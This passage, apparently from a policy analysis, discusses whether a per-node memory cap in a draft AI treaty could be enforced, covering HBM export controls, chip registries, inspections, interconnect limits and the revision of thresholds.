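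Here too, BIS measures only computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s or 574 MI325Xs. A data centre could therefore offer Chinese customers 757 H100s with 61 TB of memory, or 573 MI325Xs with 147 TB, without exceeding it. The fifty A100s that prompted Rahman's amendment exposed the same kind of gap in the draft treaty.

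### How far the HBM shortage has limited Chinese chips

Chinese companies bought large amounts of HBM before the controls began. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had access to about 13 million stacks acquired before the ban. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so this supply would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

SemiAnalysis expected memory to become Huawei's main bottleneck once the stockpile ran out. In September 2025, it forecast that CXMT, China's leading manufacturer of ordinary memory chips, would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Bloomberg reported that month that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would need 4.8 million stacks. If both figures are right, Huawei would have to get more than half of its memory from sources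 other than CXMT's production, most obviously what remained of the stockpile.

Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, well below the 300,000 or so that Bloomberg's report implies for the 910C alone. None of these numbers isolates the effect of the HBM controls, because the United States also restricts the machines that China needs to make processors, and a shortage of processors would reduce output even if memory were plentiful.

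Huawei is also developing its own HBM. In September 2025, it announced two versions for its Ascend 950 chips: one with 128 GB of capacity and 1,600 GB/s of bandwidth, and a later one with 144 GB and 4,000 GB/s. The first version has the same capacity as the 910C's memory but half its 3,200 GB/s bandwidth. Huawei intended this version for work that needs less bandwidth, so it may have chosen the lower speed to save money rather than because it couldn't manufacture faster memory.

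A newer Huawei memory design has a 4,096-bit interface, twice the width of standard HBM4, according to UA.News' *Huawei plans to unveil AI memory with a 4,096-bit interface*, which relays a Korea Herald report. A wider interface could reach the same total speed with slower individual connections. Huawei plans to present the design at a conference in February 2027, but it isn't known whether the company can manufacture it economically.

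The world market for HBM remains concentrated. The same article cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that SK hynix received 50% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter and Samsung 33%. This concentration makes sales unusually easy to control at the source. It also means that memory withheld from China doesn't go unused, and The Next Platform predicted early on that NVIDIA, AMD and other chipmakers would benefit from the extra supply.

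Supply controls have less influence on memory other than HBM. Some gaming cards are modified after sale to hold more memory, including versions of the RTX 4090 with 48 GB instead of 24. Anyone enforcing a per-node cap therefore can't always tell how much memory an owner has from the card's model name alone.

### What carries over to a per-node cap

The draft treaty leaves open which memory counts, and the January 2026 rule offers a partial answer. BIS defines total memory bandwidth to include all DRAM that a chip can read, whether HBM in the same package or GDDR on the circuit board. It excludes links to other memory that it already counts as interconnect bandwidth. A treaty could explicitly include graphics cards by adopting the first part of this definition.

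The second part works for bandwidth but doesn't help a regulator decide how much host memory to count, because a 900 GB/s link has the same speed whether it leads to 100 GB of host memory or 10 TB.

Testing is easier to transfer to a treaty. If laboratories can confirm the memory capacity of exported chips by sampling, a treaty body could sample each type of chip and multiply its capacity by the number of chips at a site. Finding the sites and counting the chips is harder, and export licensing requires neither once a shipment has reached an approved customer.

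When BIS restricted computing power, NVIDIA offered the H20, a slower chip with plenty of memory. When BIS then restricted memory bandwidth, NVIDIA offered a chip with slower memory but almost the same capacity. A per-node cap that limited only HBM would similarly encourage chip designers to use GDDR instead.

Export rules don't take back memory a company has already stockpiled, so Huawei could keep building chips after December 2024. A per-node cap, by contrast, applies to the memory an owner holds, regardless of when or where they bought it. If China joined the agreement, the cap would also apply to memory made by CXMT or Huawei.

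But a cap on each site doesn't reduce the total amount of memory. At 16 GB per stack, the 13 million stacks in SemiAnalysis's estimate hold about 208 million GB, enough to fill more than 160,000 nodes of 1,280 GB. Rahman's largest simulated network has 4,706 nodes. A national HBM shortage would therefore have to be far more severe than anything in these estimates before it limited how many capped nodes a government could equip, though a shortage might be a serious obstacle for a smaller buyer.

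## Whether a memory cap can be enforced, and how it compares with other limits

Under a memory cap, it is still physically possible to train a large model on many small nodes. Supporters expect the cap to work indirectly, because training this way takes more sites, staff and purchases, which makes it harder to keep secret. How much this helps depends on how hard the authorities look and how many of the world's chips they can account for.

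### More sites, more chances of discovery

Suppose that investigators have the same probability p of discovering each node during a run, and that finding one node makes them no more likely to find another. The probability that they discover at least one of n nodes is then

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The table gives the result for three values of p. In Rahman's simulation, the cheapest network that reaches 10^25 FLOP has 34 nodes. The network in the last column has five times as many nodes, which is consistent with his estimate of the cap's effect.

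| Chance of discovering each node | 2 nodes | 34 nodes | 170 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 16% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 83% | Over 99.9% |

The probabilities in the first column are invented. The cap makes the most difference in the middle row, where it raises the chance of discovery from small to better than even. If sites are nearly impossible to find, five times as many are still unlikely to attract attention. If they are easy to find, investigators would probably discover the operation even without a cap. The size of the increase in nodes also matters, because tripling the number to 102 would raise the middle figure only to 40%.

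Detection risks are also probably not independent across nodes. Nodes in one network share suppliers, staff and funding, so a single informant or invoice could expose dozens of them. But if the same precautions protect every site, a hundred sites may be hardly riskier than ten. Rahman expects the links between nodes to be important, since inspecting even one node can yield evidence about the rest. He also warns that newer training methods can tolerate the loss of some nodes, so he recommends coordinated inspections of all suspected sites.

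Investigators who find a node must also show that it is part of a banned run, so p has to include the chance that they can. The cap makes this easier for larger sites, because under it the owner of fifty unregistered A100s is in breach whatever the chips compute.

The cap doesn't change the first column of results, because the smallest banned runs need only two nodes with or without it.

### Registers, inspectors, informants and financial records

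The cap relies on other measures to find the additional sites. Rahman rates six measures against distributed training, including the cap itself:

| Measure | Effect against non-state groups | Effect against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
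| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are his judgement. He doesn't define "medium" or test any of the measures, and his simulator calculates the cost of a run rather than the chance of detecting it. It is also debatable whether the burden is low for research groups that own a few older servers.

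A register of chips is probably the most important of these measures. Scher and colleagues' draft would require governments to list the serial numbers and network links of chips in registered clusters, and to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. But for chips in smaller groups, including those in capped nodes, governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and to notice when someone accumulates too many.

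Rahman recommends a broader registry, in which owners report possession, transfer and disposal. Distributed training is less efficient and so needs more chips in total, which would be hard to obtain unnoticed if the registry covered most chips. He would add location checks, in which a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version of these checks as feasible in the near term. MIRI is more cautious because a well-resourced attacker could defeat the security of current chips.

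A memory cap is most useful when authorities can track large purchases of accelerators but not every chip. If they had a register showing the location of every accelerator, they could look for suspicious patterns directly, and it would matter little how many chips each site was allowed. Without any register, they would struggle to tell who was exceeding the cap.

Using informants requires no new technology. Someone who runs hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill the US Senate had passed by the time of his paper, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules. He suggests extending such rewards to reports of unauthorized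 training. But a programme run by one country can't easily reach or protect people working on another government's secret project, which explains the low rating against states.

Inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year on each other's facilities, according to Rahman. At that rate, inspectors would need more than nine years to visit 170 sites once. Inspectors can therefore use short-notice visits to follow up a tip or a suspicious purchase, but these visits can't replace the intelligence work that produces the tip.

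Financial investigators look for such purchases. The chips and servers for a run on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B would cost about $441 million in the simulation, and Rahman thinks a private company in a market economy couldn't hide spending of this size. He compares it with anti-money-laundering enforcement, which detects people who split large payments into smaller ones. His argument is convincing for hundreds of millions of dollars, but much less so for the $1.6 million two-node network. Financial monitoring also offers little protection against a government that controls its own banks and customs service.

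### Chips that no one has registered

Any threshold is weaker if many chips already belong to unknown owners. New chips are relatively easy to track because they come from few factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities made chips with features below 14 nanometres. Chips already sold are harder to trace because owners may have resold or moved them several times.

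Scher and colleagues argue that this problem would not disappear as new chips come to outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. In a hypothetical case where a register covered 99% of one million accelerators, the missing 10,000 would be enough for 625 nodes of sixteen chips.

The draft treaty therefore requires governments to find existing clusters as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to combine sales records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring and inspections. They doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

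Most technical safeguards don't help with old hardware. Location checks and expiring licences need suitable firmware, which many deployed chips lack, so Rahman expects the problem to last as long as those chips remain useful. Old chips can also supplement new ones in the same training run. The memory cap applies to hardware of any age because it is a legal rule about what an owner may hold, but inspectors still have to find the hardware to enforce it.

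### Limiting traffic inside data centres

An interconnect limit restricts how much data groups of chips can exchange. It is meant for data centres that inspectors already know about, where it would let a company serve finished models but not train new ones.

The idea relies on training creating far more traffic than answering questions. Copies of a model that train together have to exchange gradients, while copies that answer questions only need to receive and send text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB in 16-bit format, and each copy has to send and receive that amount in every step, which is about 270 GB per second if steps take 10 seconds. A group of 72 GPUs answering questions, with each GPU producing 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, needs about 1.4 MB per second, less than 1/100,000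 as much.

A July 2026 experiment compared ordinary training with text, image and video generation on the two small servers also used to test DiLoCo. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB per second in ordinary training and about 10 KB per second in text generation. Of the three kinds of generation, image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 MB per second, with peaks of 700 KB per second.

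The DiLoCo test was an attempt to get around the limit. Total traffic was much lower, but each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB per second, which the alarm could easily detect.

A threshold of 1 MB per second would be less effective against DiLoCo as a fixed speed limit than as an alarm. The ordinary training run sent more than 10 TB, which would take at least 116 days at that speed instead of about an hour and a half. The DiLoCo run sent about 100 GB, which would take 28 hours. The experiment didn't include newer compression methods, such as the one behind Covenant-72B, which would shorten that transfer further.

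For larger networks, the slowdown could still be severe. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect reasonable limits to slow training by a factor of about 100. In Rahman's simulation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs 34 nodes at 100 megabits per second but 3,082 at 10 megabits per second, which is close to the proposed limit of 8 megabits (1 MB) per second. The simulation uses nodes with sixteen chips at separate sites, so it is only a rough guide to training inside a data centre.

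The experiment has other weaknesses, most of which its authors point out. It used four GPUs, which are a poor substitute for a commercial cluster. The monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify its reports. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limit, so inspectors would need to allow exceptions. Reinforcement learning might remain possible because it consists largely of generating text, and methods that train only a small set of added weights might also remain possible. The limit would not stop training that fits within one group of chips.

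Despite this, Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the method promising because engineers could install a basic version within weeks and it doesn't reveal what a company computes. A memory cap would complement an interconnect limit, which works at known sites, because the cap is aimed at unknown ones. Extending the interconnect limit to unknown sites would require slowing everyone's internet connection. Rahman calls that burden extreme because the average US connection uploads at 57 megabits per second, about seven times the proposed limit.

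### Chips that can only communicate within a fixed set

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, proposed a related design in 2024. In their "fixed set", a chip could exchange data quickly with a limited group of chips approved in advance, but only slowly with any others. If manufacturers built this restriction into the hardware, it would apply wherever the chips went, so inspectors wouldn't have to know their location.

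No one has built such a chip. NVIDIA's H100 already has fast links within a group, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the enforced restriction on other links doesn't exist. The paper rates the chip-level version as speculative and external limits on cluster size as feasible in the near term. Development of external limits is further along. Sarbakysh and Moskvin have written software for them, and in 2026 a group called Amodo produced a prototype that uses a separate network processor to limit the bandwidth of each tray of chips.

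The effect of a fixed set depends on the speed it allows outside the group. BIS once asked for comments on a limit of 1 GB per second. That limit would hinder ordinary training across groups, but it is 80 times as fast as the internet connections in Rahman's main results, so it would hardly affect DiLoCo. Rahman's claim that a fixed set would directly block the communication DiLoCo needs is true only if the limit is far lower, perhaps near the 1 MB per second in the experiment. At that speed, the chips would also be less useful for many lawful purposes.

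*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects limits on communication to have modest benefits in the near term, but calls their long-term value "increasingly questionable" because training needs less and less communication. Compact number formats and offloading loosen a memory cap, but better compression of updates does not. A developer subject to both kinds of limit would have to overcome both.

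Hardware restrictions are also slow to introduce, and rival governments might not trust them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that optimistic experts think hardware that could verify compliance between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists consider it impossible. A memory cap needs no new chips, so governments could adopt it sooner.

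### How serious the threat from distributed training is

A memory cap is worth imposing only if someone might realistically train a powerful model on small, hidden nodes. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they have different kinds of training in mind.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call a training run distributed if one organization coordinates chips at several sites, and decentralized if many independent contributors take part without central control. Jaime Sevilla, who wrote Epoch AI's review of internet training, doubts only that decentralized projects will gather enough hardware for a frontier model this decade. Rahman is concerned with distributed runs by a single buyer.

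Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think the threat to regulation is overstated even for large companies with many sites. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing power for frontier models. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of computing power. They add that each site would be too large to hide, and that laying fibre-optic cables between sites would require visible construction work.

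The argument about cables is the weakest, because Covenant-72B needed only internet connections. The argument about ownership is stronger, at least for the largest models. Rahman's network for a run the size of GPT-5 has 46,080 H100s, and very few buyers could acquire that many. But his network for 10^25 FLOP has only 544 chips and costs about $31 million, which many companies could afford. Heim and Pilz may therefore be right about frontier models, while the much lower limits in the draft treaty remain hard to enforce. Transformer notes that reinforcement learning needs less communication and could make hidden training easier.

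Kryś and colleagues expect it to become easier to divide a run among cloud providers so that each part stays below a legal threshold, and they think identity checks and monitoring at those providers are improving too slowly. But they stress that training over slow links doesn't reduce the compute a model needs. The companies with the most chips can use the new methods too, so controls on chips remain relevant. Kryś and colleagues also suggest that export rules put more emphasis on the bandwidth and latency of GPU memory, which determine how useful a chip is for large-scale training.

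In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) are more optimistic about rented chips. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, and that these providers verify their customers, record basic data about each job and share reports on large ones. Regulators could then connect the parts of a divided run. Seferis and Fist would count the method as a success if evasion took three years or more, because the model would be outdated by then. That reasoning is weaker under a treaty that slows AI progress, because older models would stay competitive for longer. The method also doesn't cover chips that a developer owns, which are the main target of a memory cap.

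Dean Ball doubts that compute thresholds can work for long. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed the AI bill SB 1047, he argues that a fixed threshold affects more small companies as compute gets cheaper, but that raising it would miss smaller models that better methods have made just as capable. Developers can also use a published threshold to work out how finely to divide a run to stay below it. Ball considers training on millions of personal devices unlikely, and he isn't sure that training across many separate sites will work well. He would rather have governments build institutions that can cope with powerful AI than try to control who develops it.

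He mainly criticizes rules for models, but the dilemma applies to hardware thresholds too. A memory cap closes one gap in a compute threshold but gives regulators a second number to update.

Rahman accepts that existing technical measures are inadequate. He believes registers, memory and compute thresholds, informants, inspections and ordinary intelligence work can together restore the ability to monitor training, although none of them alone would stop a determined state. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be enough if governments adopted it today, but they list secret state projects among the ways it could fail.

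### Revising the thresholds

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required falls threefold each year, and conclude that the permitted cluster size would have to fall at the same rate to maintain the same level of control. After three years, the limit of sixteen H100-equivalents would fall to 0.6.

A memory limit could fall more slowly. Optimal model size grows with the square root of training compute, so if a given quality takes a third of the compute, the model can be about 1.7 times smaller. This assumes that better algorithms don't change the best ratio of data to parameters. The table compares this pace with the slower one Rahman assumes under the treaty, where algorithms improve 1.5-fold per year.

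| Years after adoption | Compute limit, 3× progress (H100-equivalents) | Memory limit, 3× progress | Compute limit, 1.5× progress (H100-equivalents) | Memory limit, 1.5× progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 | 1,280 GB |
| 1 | 5.3 | 739 GB | 10.7 | 1,045 GB |
| 2 | 1.8 | 427 GB | 7.1 | 853 GB |
| 3 | 0.6 | 246 GB | 4.7 | 697 GB |

These memory limits don't account for training methods that need fewer bytes per parameter, which would require lowering the limits further. At the faster pace, a workstation with four 80 GB GPUs would have to be registered after three years. Scher and colleagues warn that regulators would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is one reason their treaty also restricts research on AI algorithms, a much more controversial measure than registering chips.

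Falling chip prices, by contrast, are a reason to raise the threshold. Computing power per dollar currently grows 1.37-fold per year. At that rate, the sixteen H100-equivalents that cost about $500,000 in 2025 would cost around $104,000 five years later, and far more people would own enough to need registration. SB 1047 addressed this by adding a cost of $100 million to its compute threshold, so that the minimum amount of compute covered would rise as prices fell. A treaty that has to keep pace with better algorithms can't do the same, because its thresholds need to go down.

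Under the draft, a technical body would propose changes, and the United States and China, as the initial members of its Executive Council, could each veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's director could immediately change the size at which clusters are covered, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The draft gives governments 120 days to first move their chips into declared facilities, so if either country refused to extend an emergency reduction, the old limit could return before owners had moved the additional chips.
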